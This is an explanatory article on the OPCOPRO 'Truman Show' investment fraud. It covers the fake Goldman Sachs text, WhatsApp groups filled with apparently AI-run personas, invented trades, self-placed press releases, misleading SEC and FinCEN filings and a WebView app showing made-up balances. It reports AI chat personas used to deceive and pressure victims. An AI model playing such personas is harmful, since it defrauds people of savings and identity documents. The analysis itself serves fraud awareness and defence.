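# The OPCOPRO "Truman Show" investment fraud reported by Check Point in January 2026

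## What Check Point found and what is known about it

OPCOPRO was the brand name of an online investment fraud that reached Hebrew speakers, and perhaps others, from October 2025. It began with a text message from someone posing as a well-known financial firm, who promised a return of more than 70% on a stock and gave a link to a WhatsApp group. In the group, two supposed experts and many seemingly satisfied investors discussed the market every day for weeks. The experts then invited the newcomer to join an exclusive trading platform through an app in Apple's and Google's official stores. Victims had to upload a photograph of an identity document to open an account, then deposit money by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The people running the fraud kept the deposits and did no trading, but made up rising balances to show in the app.

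Nearly everything known about the operation comes from one report, *The Truman Show Scam*, by the Israeli security company Check Point. The title refers to the 1998 film *The Truman Show*, whose hero does not know that his home town is a television set and that everyone around him is an actor. Check Point did not identify the fraud's operators.

### The kind of fraud it was

Check Point says the operators relied heavily on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots. An LLM can write market commentary, answer a nervous investor's question or hold a conversation in Hebrew, and it can do this for many people at once. How much of the work LLMs did in this case is open to dispute.

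The experts in the chat group were personas, which are invented identities with a name, a picture and a manner of writing. A person or software can play a persona, and someone who sees only the messages may be unable to tell which. In Check Point's interpretation, the apparent investors around the victim were also personas, added to make the group look larger.

OPCOPRO follows the pattern of earlier investment-club scams, in which a supposed expert leads a chat group and steers its members into worthless or non-existent investments. FMA (2024), from New Zealand's financial regulator, warned of a scheme that started with advertisements for free trading lessons or tips and spread over several WhatsApp groups, websites and trading platforms whose names kept changing. The regulator cautioned that some of the platforms might hold overseas licences, or might point to flattering media articles that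 they had written and distributed themselves. Own Your Online's *Investment scam linked to remote access* (2025), a New Zealand government alert, described WhatsApp groups that looked popular but consisted mostly of bots. It was published in August 2025, two months before the first known OPCOPRO messages.

In romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, a fraudster builds a personal bond with each victim, usually over weeks, and only then proposes a fake investment. Kinetz (2026), in *Four days to make victims fall in love*, described the bonding stage through the experience of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers had brought to a scam centre in Myanmar. He had four days to make each victim fall in love. He wrote as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean, and on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles while supervisors walked among the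 desks with electric batons. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in a month. His software ran on AI models from American companies.

OPCOPRO belongs with the investment-club scams, and Check Point's account of it describes no courtship. Like romance-baiting scammers, though, the operators kept up weeks of friendly contact before mentioning money. Check Point drew the comparison itself when it wrote that LLMs were turning manual pig butchering into something that could grow across languages and regions.

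### From August 2025 to January 2026

According to Check Point, the operators registered five web addresses for OPCOPRO-branded sites between August and December 2025, using cheap registrars and privacy services that hid the registrants' details. The first of these registrations is the earliest dated trace of the fraud. The text messages began in October.

OPCOPRO's press release of 18 November, *OPCO Announces an Institutional Trading Program and RWA-Based Digital Finance Projects* (2025), advertised a partnership with "GS" and a trading programme with a two-month cycle. RWA stands for real-world assets, meaning claims on ordinary property recorded on a blockchain. The company gave its location as "Denver, CO, China" and spelled its name three different ways. At least one more release about the same supposed partnership went out the next day.

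Check Point published its report on 8 January 2026, according to the company's archive. By then Google had removed the Android version of the app, but the iPhone version was still available. The timing may have been awkward for the operators, who had announced in the November release a round of "equity financing" for January 2026, open only to members of the trading programme. It is not known whether they went ahead with it.

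According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud*, Check Point discovered the scam in October. But Check Point says the scam began targeting people that month, and does not give the day its researchers first noticed it. The registrations go back to August, so the operators could have been at work before October without Check Point noticing.

### What Check Point could and could not see

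The app did almost nothing on the phone and showed none of the usual signs of malware, so Check Point's mobile researchers learned little from its code, permissions, certificate and behaviour, which are usually enough to judge an app. They recognised the fraud only after connecting the app to the chat groups that led people to it, the server that supplied its contents and the publicity around the brand. They also contacted the firm named in the text message, which replied that the message was not genuine. Check Point identifies it only as a prominent financial firm, but Hackread's *New OPCOPRO Scam Uses AI and Fake WhatsApp Groups to Defraud Victim* names it as Goldman Sachs, which fits the "GS" in the press release.

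It is unclear how the researchers got into the groups. One of them may have answered a text message and played along, or a victim may have handed over the chats. This affects how far to trust the description, because someone who joins on the first day and stays for weeks sees what a victim sees, while someone working from forwarded screenshots sees only a selection. Check Point mentions victims who reported similar approaches through Google Ads and Telegram, so it had at least second-hand accounts from people outside the WhatsApp groups, but it quotes none of them.

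Check Point's fullest view was of WhatsApp groups, though it does not say how many it saw. The conversation it describes there was in Hebrew, and it documents no conversation with a victim in any other language. It also reports fluent messages in many languages and says the operation could move from region to region. Such movement is plausible, since LLMs translate well, but the claim about many languages is better read as a judgement of what the operators could do than as a record of what they did.

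Check Point does not say how many victims there were or how much money they lost. It does not name the operators or report any arrests. It lists what victims lose (deposits, identity documents and perhaps more money later to a second fraud) but describes no individual cases.

Check Point did not report how much money the fraud took in, which is a little surprising. It published the addresses of three cryptocurrency wallets that received deposits, and payments in those currencies leave a public trail, so somebody could have worked out a partial total. That total would have been rough, since it would have left out bank transfers and might have included money from other frauds, but it would have been the first firm figure in the case.

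Other researchers can check much of what Check Point published: the web addresses, the server behind the app, digital fingerprints of both versions of the app and a list of the press releases. The 18 November release is still on the business pages of a local American newspaper, the Minster Community Post, where anyone can read the claim about "GS" without relying on Check Point. There is therefore good evidence that the brand and its false front existed. No public evidence establishes the size of the fraud, and the evidence for AI's role in it is mainly what Check Point's researchers inferred from the messages, pictures and websites.

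### Check Point's commercial interest

The report also advertises Harmony Mobile, Check Point's security product for phones, in a section on how the product would have helped. Check Point writes that its detections "came ahead of Google's removal" of the app, but gives no date for either.

A long passage before that section is addressed to chief information security officers, who buy such products. In it, Check Point argues that an employee who falls for OPCOPRO also puts the employer at risk. In its example, the operators get hold of an executive's identity document, call his company's outsourced help desk at two on a Sunday morning, say that he has lost his phone, and persuade the staff to give them access to his account. The scenario is plausible, but Check Point presents it as hypothetical and names no company where it happened.

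Check Point Research's weekly bulletin *12th January* (2026) repeated the finding in two sentences and added that Harmony Endpoint, a different product, protects against the threat. Similar lines follow several other items in the bulletin, so this looks more like standard practice than special promotion tied to OPCOPRO.

Check Point's commercial interest gives little reason to doubt the web addresses or the analysis of the app, because outsiders could test both and errors would embarrass the company. Its sweeping claims call for more caution, especially the claim that OPCOPRO is "a new model of cyber fraud" which older defences will miss. That claim is much harder to test, and it benefits a company with a newer defence to sell.

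### What has come out since

As of early December 2026, very little is known about the fraud beyond Check Point's report. The press accounts mostly repeat that report, so five such articles amount to one source. *AI-driven 'Truman Show' trading scam hits app stores* (Salmon, 2026) and *AI-generated scams* (Go, 2026) both restated it within about a week of publication, with the names of two Check Point experts, Nir Horovitz and Yediya Vachnish, but no evidence from outside the company. SC Media's *AI leveraged for Truman Show-esque investment fraud* summarizes Infosecurity Magazine's summary.

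Local media in Philadelphia covered the scam in March 2026 and described the losses more vividly than earlier accounts had. Han (2026), in *"Truman Show Scam" bilking unsuspecting victims out of money*, told television viewers that the scam was draining bank accounts of "thousands upon thousands of dollars". Han quoted only a Check Point spokesman, and no victim appeared. RNB Philly's *Truman Show Scam* also put the losses in the thousands and attributed the claim to "investigators".

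Israel is the natural place to look for a real case, given the language of the groups. No Israeli news report on OPCOPRO has turned up, though a short item in Hebrew could easily have been missed. Nobody has published figures for individual victims' losses either. Ynetnews' *AI-powered scam Hits Israeli investors, deepfakes and fake stocks fuel major losses* covers a different WhatsApp fraud, built around shares of the listed company Ostin Technology Group, in which two of the victims lost 250,000 and 150,000 shekels.

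No regulator is known to have named OPCOPRO in a warning either. The nearest thing to one is the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser launches crackdown on fraudulent Colorado businesses* (2026), which covers action against thousands of fraudulently filed companies, some with links to investment fraud. The press release gave a Denver address, but there is no sign so far that OPCOPRO was among those companies.

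Codekeeper's *AI-Powered 'Truman Show' Scam Creates Fake Investment Reality for Victims* wrongly calls the scheme "a $6.5 billion fraud" in its summary line. That figure is the FBI's total for investment fraud of every kind reported to it in 2024, before the operators had registered any OPCOPRO websites. The short item credits Infosecurity Magazine, whose article ended by saying that investment fraud had cost victims over $6.5 billion "last year", according to the FBI. The body of Codekeeper's item correctly describes the figure as the cost of investment fraud in general.

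The OECD's *AI-Powered 'Truman Show Scam' Creates Synthetic Realities for Fraud* could be mistaken for official confirmation of the harm. It is an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and it states that the scam "has led to significant financial losses and identity theft". But the summary is labelled as AI-written, and the page carries a notice against reporting its contents as the OECD's official view. AI also generated the explanation of why the case counts as an "incident", which is that the harm has already happened. That explanation draws on an article about the scam and cites no victim or sum. Some people very probably did lose money, since the operators ran the scam for months and had wallets ready to receive deposits, but the number of victims and the amount lost are unknown.

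## How victims were drawn in: the message, the chat group and the staged trades

### The first message

The text message that led many victims to the WhatsApp group promised them a return of more than 70% on a "skyrocketing stock". Hackread and *The Truman Show Scam*, a ZoneAlarm blog post, both name Goldman Sachs as the supposed sender. ZoneAlarm is Check Point's consumer brand, so the name very likely comes from Check Point's own researchers.

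The message was a poor forgery. Check Point points out that the phone's messaging app had marked it as possible spam and that the sender's label looked wrong. The text did not greet the recipient by name or mention an account, and the link did not lead to a website belonging to the bank. The operators may not have minded these flaws much, because texts are cheap to send in bulk and only a few people needed to follow the link. Anyone who followed it had also shown that they were not put off by a stranger's offer of 70%.

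Goldman Sachs warns in a public notice that impostors use its name on websites, apps and social media to offer investment advice and ask for money, and that they often take the names of real employees. The OPCOPRO operators seem to have used the bank's name but invented the employees. Inventing an employee helps a fraudster because no real person can come forward and deny having written the messages.

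Some victims came through Google Ads or Telegram instead. Someone who clicks on an advertisement makes the first move, unlike someone who receives a text, and so may not feel approached. *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams*, an alert from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mentions people who clicked on a social media advertisement and then found that someone had added them to an investment chat.

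The targets ended up in a private WhatsApp group, whichever route they came by. Outsiders can't see the messages in such a group, and its administrators choose whom to admit and remove. If the offer were on a public page, a stranger could post a warning under it, and the bank could find the page and ask the platform to remove it.

### The experts and the crowd

Two personas led the group, named "Professor James" and "Lily", his assistant, according to Hackread. Check Point judged their profile pictures to be AI-generated and found nobody with their names and roles on LinkedIn, in professional databases or in public records. The SEC alleges that several earlier "investment clubs" also had a professor who commented on the markets and an assistant who dealt with the members.

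Every day the leaders posted market outlooks, comments on the wider economy, summaries of the day's trades and reports they attributed to well-known banks. They also answered questions, always with confidence. Nobody asked for money for weeks, so a newcomer could easily mistake the group for a free investing course. Some of the commentary may have been sound, but market news is easy to copy, so accurate posts did not prove that the leaders could trade or were real people.

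The group typically had about 90 participants. The staged members among them asked convenient questions, thanked the leaders and, by Hackread's account, posted screenshots of their profits. Check Point told Salmon that the groups showed "no dissent, no debate, and constant positive reinforcement". In a group of 90 real daily traders, some would complain about losing money and some would disagree with the professor.

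It is unclear how many real people were in each group. A Check Point spokesman told Han that there were "no real people in there", but each group must have included at least one, the intended victim. If the operators put several victims in the same group, one who had been won over by the staged members could have helped to persuade the others, while a sceptical one could have raised doubts among them.

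Some staged members also wrote to victims privately. They were friendly, answered questions, gave examples of their supposed earnings and encouraged the victim to take part. Check Point believes that bots wrote these messages, though people could have. The private chat looked to the victim like a second opinion from someone with nothing to sell. It probably also helped the operators deal with doubts out of the group's sight, because many people who would not question a professor in front of 90 others will admit their doubts to a friendly fellow member.

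Nothing in Check Point's account suggests that the leaders threatened anyone. Other fraudsters have suppressed disagreement more crudely, with threats. The Washington State Department of Financial Institutions describes a different WhatsApp group whose leader, posing as a Merrill Lynch professional, told investors he would remove them and label them "malicious short sellers" if they did not follow his strategy.

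### How the fake members gave themselves away

Check Point gives four signs that the members were not real. Their phone numbers were unreachable and belonged to internet calling services, which can supply a number without a SIM card or a handset. Databases that match numbers to names linked these numbers to unrelated people. The profile pictures appeared nowhere else online. The messages were similar in structure, tone and timing.

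Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation in a single case. Some people use internet numbers for privacy, name databases go out of date when a number changes hands, and many people have never put their photograph on a public website. A whole group of cheerful investors with the same peculiarities is hard to explain innocently. Check Point does not say how many of the 90 or so members it checked, which makes the strength of the finding harder to judge. Still, the four signs come from different kinds of evidence and all support the same conclusion.

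A victim could have made most of these checks without special tools. They could have started by calling two or three members, since a real enthusiast who writes every day will usually answer eventually or call back. An image search takes a minute. The similarity between the messages is harder for a member to notice, because people reading a group chat on a phone see a few lines at a time and seldom compare congratulations posted on different days.

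### Why a unanimous crowd persuades

The best-known measurements of how a unanimous group affects one person's judgement come from the American psychologist Solomon Asch. His *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which groups of seven to nine male students compared the lengths of lines and gave their answers aloud. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People who do this task without such pressure are wrong less than 1% of the time. The 123 students Asch tested accepted the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter never did.

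When Asch then varied the size of the group, students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents hardly raised the rate, which was 31.2% with 15. By this measure, the OPCOPRO groups were far larger than they needed to be. The extra members may have served mainly to make the club look established and keep the chat busy.

Unanimity mattered much more than the size of the majority. When Asch gave the student one partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority cut errors to 9%. Seeing that disagreement is possible seems to matter more than hearing the right answer. One persistent doubter might therefore have harmed the operators more than the loss of 50 admirers.

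Asch's subjects were American students in the 1950s who lost nothing by answering wrongly. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 202 people recruited on the University of Bern campus and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the error rate fell to 25%. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, the share of people answering yes differed by an average of 38 percentage points depending on what the rest of the group had said.

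OPCOPRO victims had savings at stake, which is much more than a franc. The earlier research that Franzen and Mader review is divided on whether larger sums make people think for themselves. In one experiment with eyewitness tasks, a chance to win $20 roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. In another, rewards made people less inclined to follow others when predicting share prices. So it is uncertain whether the prospect of losing money would have protected a victim from the group's influence.

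Asch's students could see which line was the right answer, and many of those who went along with the majority suspected it was wrong. Psychologists call this kind of conformity, driven by the wish to fit in, normative influence. Informational influence is the use of other people's opinions as evidence about the facts. It probably had more effect in OPCOPRO, because someone who knows little about shares has few facts of his own to set against the group's.

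A field experiment with real money shows how strong peer influence can be. For *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (2014), Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues worked with a Brazilian brokerage that offered a new investment to 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives. The minimum stake was over $1,000, about half of the median client's monthly income. A lottery decided which of the clients who wanted the investment could have it, so the researchers could separate the effect of knowing that a friend wanted it from the effect of knowing that the friend owned it.

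They looked at clients whose friend or relative had chosen to buy:

| What the broker told the client | Share of clients who chose to buy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the other person's choice | 42% |
| The other person wanted to buy but lost the lottery | 71% |
| The other person wanted to buy and got the investment | 93% |

The first increase, from 42% to 71%, comes from treating someone else's choice as information. The second comes from the other person owning the investment, and clients' answers to a later survey suggest that this was partly because they didn't want to be left behind. The staged members imitated both influences by saying they trusted the leaders' trades and showing their supposed gains from them.

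Bursztyn and colleagues also found that people learned most from others when the first investor understood finance and the second did not. A professor and a newcomer are in roughly that position, which may explain why the operators used experts as well as a crowd. In the Brazilian study, though, copying was sensible because the other investor was a real person who had decided to buy. The clients also knew each other well, so the percentages cannot be applied to strangers in a chat group.

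The victims believed the other group members were people, but group pressure may not depend on that belief. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 participants discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots, and told them they were talking to AI. The chatbots used the same arguments in every case, so only the number of chatbots differed. When the chatbots disagreed with a participant, three of them shifted the participant's opinion towards their side by about half a point on a six-point scale, while a single one shifted it slightly the other way. Five chatbots had no more effect than three. The effect appeared on only one of the two topics, so this is fairly weak evidence, but it is consistent with Asch's.

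The effect of weeks of daily contact is harder to determine. Check Point says victims grew attached to the group, until leaving it felt like walking away from people who had given them time and care. This is plausible, but the experiments cannot confirm it, since the students in Bern spent a single session among strangers. Franzen and Mader list as an open question whether pressure is stronger among people who know each other. Asch did notice that students who gave in early were unable to stop as the session went on, which would fit a victim who agrees to small things for weeks before agreeing to a large one.

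The wait before the offer probably also left the group with its most trusting members, since anyone who grew suspicious in the first fortnight could leave. It gave the leaders time to build what looked like a record of success.

### Trades announced after the close

That record consisted of tables of profitable trades, which appeared in the group every day and drew happy reactions from the staged members. Check Point noticed that the leaders always reported trades after the trading day had ended and never sent an alert while a trade was open. The stories around the profits also followed identical templates. Elsewhere, Check Point writes that victims were told when to buy and sell, which seems inconsistent with the lack of alerts. Those instructions may have come later, once victims had joined the platform.

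The leaders named shares in the evening, so they could choose one that had already risen or make up the whole trade. If they had named a share in the morning, everyone could have watched it fall that afternoon.

The fraudsters seem to have made up at least one trade carelessly. The group reported a trade in Viatris, an American drug company (ticker VTRS), at a price the share never reached that day. Anyone can check a claim like this, because financial websites publish the daily high and low of every listed share.

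In an invented example, a share trades between $10.20 and $10.60 on a certain day, and an expert claims to have bought it that day at $9.80 and sold it at $10.50, for a gain of about 7%. The selling price is possible, but nobody sold the share for less than $10.20 that day, so the expert could not have bought it at $9.80. Even a trader who bought at the day's low and sold at its high would have made only about 3.9%.

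An honest trade can fail this check for two reasons. Some websites adjust old prices when a company splits its shares or pays a dividend, and the published range may leave out trading before the market opens and after it closes. A small discrepancy may therefore mean nothing, but if neither reason applies, a price well outside the range means the trade did not happen as described.

The operators could have avoided this mistake by using real prices, and their record would still have been worthless. A second invented example shows why. Imagine that an expert follows 20 shares, that each has a 10% chance of rising by at least 3% on any given day, and that they move independently of one another. The chance that a particular share fails to rise that much is 0.9. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.12. On the remaining 88% of days, at least one share rises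 by 3% or more:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Even with no skill, the expert could expect to have a real winner to show on 17 or 18 evenings over 20 trading days. If he had to choose one of the shares each morning, he could expect to be right on only two days. A member who sees only the evening tables cannot tell luck from skill, because the expert never mentions the other 19 shares.

Real shares tend to rise and fall together rather than independently, so winners cluster on good days and more days have none than the formula predicts. But an expert can choose from the thousands of shares traded in the United States, not just 20. With 50 shares and the same assumptions, at least one would rise by 3% on 99.5% of days.

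A better test of an expert is whether he names the share and the price before the trade, and afterwards reports his losses as well as his gains. According to Check Point, the OPCOPRO leaders never named the share and price in advance, and their tables showed profits. Tips given in advance can also mislead. The SEC warns of group chats in which fraudsters recommend a share they already own. If enough members buy it, the price rises as predicted, and the fraudsters then sell at the members' expense.

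## The fake company, the app and what was taken

While the chat group was still discussing shares, its leaders introduced members to OPCOPRO. According to Check Point, they described it as a financial firm registered in the United States with international operations. As evidence, they offered websites, a well-known partner, official registrations and what looked like press coverage. Members who looked the company up would have found plenty of material, all of it supplied by the operators.

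### Five websites and a borrowed partner

Check Point found five OPCOPRO websites with the same branding and claims. One address was the brand's name, and the other four each added one letter to the end. Spare addresses are useful to fraudsters because browsers and phone companies may block a site once enough people report it. That would explain why the operators kept registering new ones until December, although it is unclear which site victims saw at which time. Like many honest businesses, all five sites used Cloudflare, which relays traffic between visitors and a website and so hides the location of the website's own server.

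The sites had long menus advertising institutional services and legal documents, but the links did not work. Check Point considers this one sign that AI made the sites. Clicking the links was also one of the quickest ways for a visitor to check the company, because a firm that takes people's savings needs to show them its terms, fees and risk warnings.

The group leaders claimed a partnership with Oppenheimer Holdings, a real American investment bank and brokerage, although the first text messages had used the name of Goldman Sachs. Check Point found no public, corporate or regulatory evidence of the partnership, but does not mention asking Oppenheimer. Members could check such a claim by asking the supposed partner, using contact details from its own website rather than a link in the chat.

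### What a Form D shows

The leaders also mentioned filings with the SEC, but Check Point does not name the type. The most likely type is Form D, a short notice that companies file when they sell securities privately, since the form is easy to submit and looks official.

Under US law, a company selling shares or other securities must register the offering with the SEC, which involves extensive disclosure, or qualify for an exemption. A set of rules called Regulation D contains some widely used exemptions. According to the SEC's *Private Placements under Regulation D*, a company that relies on them must file a Form D within 15 days of its first sale. The form briefly describes the company, its managers and promoters, and the offering. Anyone can look it up in EDGAR, the SEC's public database.

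A Form D there shows only that a company told the SEC about an offering. The agency's staff take no action on the form, according to the SEC's *Investor Alert*, and the SEC never approves an offering of any kind. Fraudsters have cited Form D filings as proof that the SEC had registered them, but a company files the form when it is relying on an exemption from registration.

Even a genuine Form D would have fitted OPCOPRO's offer badly. The November press release advertised "equity financing" to members of the trading programme. Rule 506(c) allows a company to advertise a private offering to the public, but only "accredited" investors may buy, and the company must take reasonable steps to verify that they qualify. Individuals usually qualify through an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years, or a net worth above $1 million excluding their home. Check Point describes OPCOPRO's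 identity check but mentions no question about income or wealth.

The mismatch suggests that the operators were using terms from securities law without trying to follow it. It does not prove that the offer broke this particular rule, because other exemptions exist and different rules can apply to buyers outside the United States.

### What an MSB registration shows

The other official record the leaders mentioned was registration as a money services business (MSB), a category of US firms that includes money transmitters. Most such firms must register with the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) within 180 days of being set up. An entry in the public register consists of the firm's name, address, activities, number of branches, the states where it operates and a couple of dates.

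The firm supplies all of this information itself. FinCEN's *MSB Registration Web site* (2012) says that the agency publishes the information exactly as it receives it, without verifying it, and that a listing is not an endorsement by any government agency. FinCEN's position has not changed since then.

In December 2024, ten months before the first OPCOPRO text messages, FinCEN (2024) warned that scammers were registering as money services businesses with false information and then claiming that the agency had vetted, approved or licensed them. They did this on websites, in apps, on social media and through wire news services. Some put copies of their registration in press releases or sent victims to the official search page. Some were running cryptocurrency investment frauds, including pig butchering.

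Sending victims to the official search page is an effective trick because the page is a real government website and it lists the company's name. A victim who has been told to verify firms with official sources may feel he has done so.

With few exceptions, an MSB needs a licence from each US state where it operates, and the public can look up these licences in the NMLS Consumer Access database. FinCEN analysed a selection of fraudulent registrations and found that the firms generally shared street addresses and had no state licences. Even a state licence would have covered only moving money, and OPCOPRO was offering to invest it. A US record also would not have shown whether the firm could serve customers in Israel, which has its own securities regulator.

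It is uncertain which filings, if any, OPCOPRO made. Check Point writes of "real but meaningless compliance artifacts", which suggests that its researchers saw at least some genuine records, and describes them as self-reported and unverified. But it gives no filing number, date or legal name. No Form D or MSB entry under the name OPCOPRO has turned up, though the operators could have filed under another company's name or misspelled their own, as they did elsewhere. Anyone who kept the registration details shown in the chat could probably settle the question quickly.

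Filing false information with the MSB register is itself illegal. Civil penalties for wilful violations can reach $10,289 a day, but they are unlikely to deter people who have not been identified.

### The press release of 18 November

OPCOPRO's surviving press release gives the company's name as "OPCO" in the headline and first sentence, then mostly as "OPCORPO", a misspelling that occurs four times, including once in the contact details. The correct name appears twice in the paragraph about the company and again in the web address. The phone app was listed in the stores under a fourth version, "O-PCOPRO". A real firm would normally notice that it had misspelled its own name four times in an announcement.

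The operators identified their supposed partner in the release only as "GS". They quoted nobody from GS and did not explain what it would contribute or when it had agreed to the partnership. A reader who had already received a text message in Goldman Sachs's name could assume that GS was the bank. The abbreviation may also have made the release harder for the bank to find, because a search for its full name would have missed it.

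The first four phases listed for the trading programme are enrolment, strategy, portfolio building and a two-month trading cycle. The fifth entry is a job title, "Chief Strategy Executive Officer", followed by a person's name. That name and the media contact's name may be invented, or may belong to real people with no connection to the fraud.

The release promises no particular return and does not mention the SEC, an MSB registration or any regulator. Members heard about those in the chat groups. Bland wording was perhaps safer for the operators, since a published promise of returns of several hundred percent might have attracted complaints. The release also omits any fees, minimum investment or risk warning.

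The release's opening line gives the location as "Denver, CO, China", and the contact details at the bottom list the same city, state and country as separate entries in the same order. Software probably built the opening line from a form that the customer had filled in, and choosing the wrong country from a menu would be enough to produce the error. Neither "Denver" nor "China" is therefore evidence of where the operators were. The mistake does suggest that no careful editor read the first line before the release went out.

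### How the release reached newspaper websites

The release came through King Newswire, a press-release distributor. Traditional distributors send announcements to journalists, who decide whether to report them. Finance Magnates' *Keyword bombing targets retail traders in recipe for disaster, report warns* explains that some newer distributors, especially in the cryptocurrency business, sell guaranteed publication. For a few thousand dollars, a customer can get an announcement onto dozens of partner websites without editorial review. Some of the sites post the text automatically and label it "Press Release" rather than "Sponsored Content", so it looks less like an advertisement.

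The article reports that a firm called Chainstory analysed 2,893 cryptocurrency press releases published between June and November 2025. Chainstory traced 62% to projects it classed as high-risk or outright scams. Only about 2% announced something substantial, such as a merger or a funding round. The article does not explain how Chainstory defined "high-risk", so the 62% is not a measure of proven fraud. OPCOPRO's release dates from the same months and has the mixture of AI, blockchain and vague partnership claims that Chainstory complains about, but it is unclear whether it was in the sample.

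Many newspapers have pages of share prices and financial news that another company runs for them. Each page's address is a subdomain, which adds a word such as "business" or "markets" to the front of the newspaper's usual web address. It can lead to the other company's server while still displaying the newspaper's name. Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues (2023), in *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services*, traced 32 of these subdomains to servers connected with one American company, FinancialContent. One of the 32, which belonged to the Minster Community Post, now carries the OPCOPRO release.

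The researchers, from the security company Mandiant, were studying political propaganda with no known connection to OPCOPRO. Many kinds of customers can pay for a press release, so the shared subdomain does not link the two. Their work shows how a text can appear under a newspaper's name without the newspaper choosing it. Serabian and colleagues cite a 2013 case in which Boston.com, a sister site of *The Boston Globe*, carried a false story that the economist Paul Krugman had filed for bankruptcy. A former editor there said that neither organisation had approved or reviewed the story, and that such stories came as an extra with the share prices.

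OPCOPRO's release seems to have reached newspaper sites by a similar route. The Community Post's page has a notice that its share prices come from CloudQuote, a FinancialContent service. The same text and notice appear on the stock-market pages of another newspaper, the *Observer-Reporter*. The page also has a subscription offer, and readers could easily take the release for the newspaper's own reporting.

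Check Point's appendix lists five more publications of OPCOPRO material on four sites, including two on Digital Journal. One announcement was presented as a "joint market study" by two major institutions. Such articles usually carried a disclaimer that nobody had verified the contents. Check Point found no coverage in reputable financial media.

Other fraudsters build imitation news sites. PYMNTS's *CTM360 Identifies 17,000 Fake News Sites Promoting Investment Fraud* reports that CTM360, a security company, counted more than 17,000 of them across 50 countries. Paying for space on a real newspaper's site is less work, and the usual advice to check the web address doesn't help, because the address includes the newspaper's name.

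The publicity may have been timed for the members of the first groups. Someone recruited in October could have been deciding whether to invest when the releases appeared in mid-November. Publishing a release on a hundred sites may bring in few extra readers, because search engines tend to hide identical copies of a text, according to Finance Magnates. That would hardly have mattered to the operators, who could post the links in the chat themselves.

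### What the app did

The leaders presented the trading platform as the next step for selected members of the group. They said it used AI and mathematical trading strategies, and that large financial institutions relied on it. Its listing in the official app stores made it look safer, but fake trading apps had appeared in both stores before. *Fake trading apps on Google Play and App Store* (Monsanto, 2024) reports on some that the security company Group-IB found in a global pig-butchering scheme.

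The OPCOPRO app was a WebView app, meaning it was built mainly around a component that displays web pages. When a user opened it, the app requested a page from the operators' backend server and showed whatever the server sent. Using it was like using a website in a browser, except that such apps normally have no address bar. The server's address was a meaningless string of letters unrelated to the brand, which might have worried customers if they had seen it.

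Check Point found no trading logic, market data processing or portfolio management functions in the app. Their absence would not by itself make an app fraudulent, because real banks and brokers also calculate balances on their servers, and some of their apps display web pages. The deciding factor is whether the figures shown correspond to real money or investments.

Suppose a customer deposits $5,000 with a real broker and buys shares. The broker buys them on the market, and they are held for the customer. The balance in the app reflects the value of those shares, and auditors and regulators can compare the two. If the customer sent the $5,000 to OPCOPRO instead, the operators kept it. They could show a balance of $5,300 the next day by having the backend send that number with a matching chart and list of trades. A week later they could show $7,000, or a sudden loss, without buying any shares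 or updating the app.

This design also explains why the usual examination of the app found no malware. Security software looks for code that does something harmful on the phone, such as reading text messages, capturing passwords or contacting a server already known to be dangerous. OPCOPRO's code opened a web page, and the victims typed in their details and sent the money themselves. The app did request some permissions that it did not appear to use, which Check Point took as a sign of a reused template. A scanner can tell that an app displays a balance, but not whether the money exists. The operators could also change the contents on their server at any time, so a clean scan did not guarantee that the app would later show the same page.

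Check Point's report calls the app "inherently malicious by design", but a company spokesman told Han that the app "isn't malicious" and that it points to a malicious website. The spokesman was talking about the code, while the report's description also takes into account what the operators built the app for.

The developers had written the backend's address into the app's code, so if someone had shut that address down, installed copies would probably have stopped working until the operators released an update.

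The app also contained a "cooperation agreement", which mentioned OPCOPRO and repeated the claimed link to a financial institution. Check Point says that the agreement had no legal validity and that the operators used it to make their requests for documents and money seem formal. People expect to accept an agreement when they open an investment account, so this one would have seemed normal. But a contract protects a customer only if there is an identifiable company on the other side, and nobody has identified one behind OPCOPRO.

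### A return of 370% to 700%

The leaders said the platform could return between 370% and 700% within a few months. A $1,000 investment would grow to $4,700 at the lower rate and $8,000 at the higher one.

Some simple arithmetic shows how implausible this is. If "a few months" means three, an investor could repeat the process four times a year. Starting with $1,000 and reinvesting everything at the lower rate, he would have:

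$1,000 × 4.7⁴ ≈ $488,000 after one year

$1,000 × 4.7⁸ ≈ $238 million after two years

At the higher rate, $1,000 would grow to about $4.1 million in the first year. No trading system could keep this up for long, because its own orders would soon be large enough to move the prices it depended on. Anyone who had such a system could also become rich from $1,000 within two years, so they wouldn't need to recruit strangers by text message.

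The same promise sounds less extravagant as a daily return. Three months contain about 63 trading days, and a gain of 2.5% on each, compounded, comes to roughly 370%. Members had been reading about profitable trades every evening for weeks. If the reported gains were about that size, which is not known, the promise could have looked like a continuation of what they had already seen. That reasoning would wrongly assume that every day is profitable and that every trade uses the investor's whole capital.

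### The identity check and the deposits

Before they could trade, users had to pass what looked like a KYC ("know your customer") check, which real financial firms must run to verify their customers' identities and prevent money laundering. OPCOPRO asked for a full legal name, a government identity number and a photograph of the identity document. The request probably made the platform seem more legitimate, since users had seen it before at real banks. Check Point adds that it made users less likely to pull out, because they had already given something of their own.

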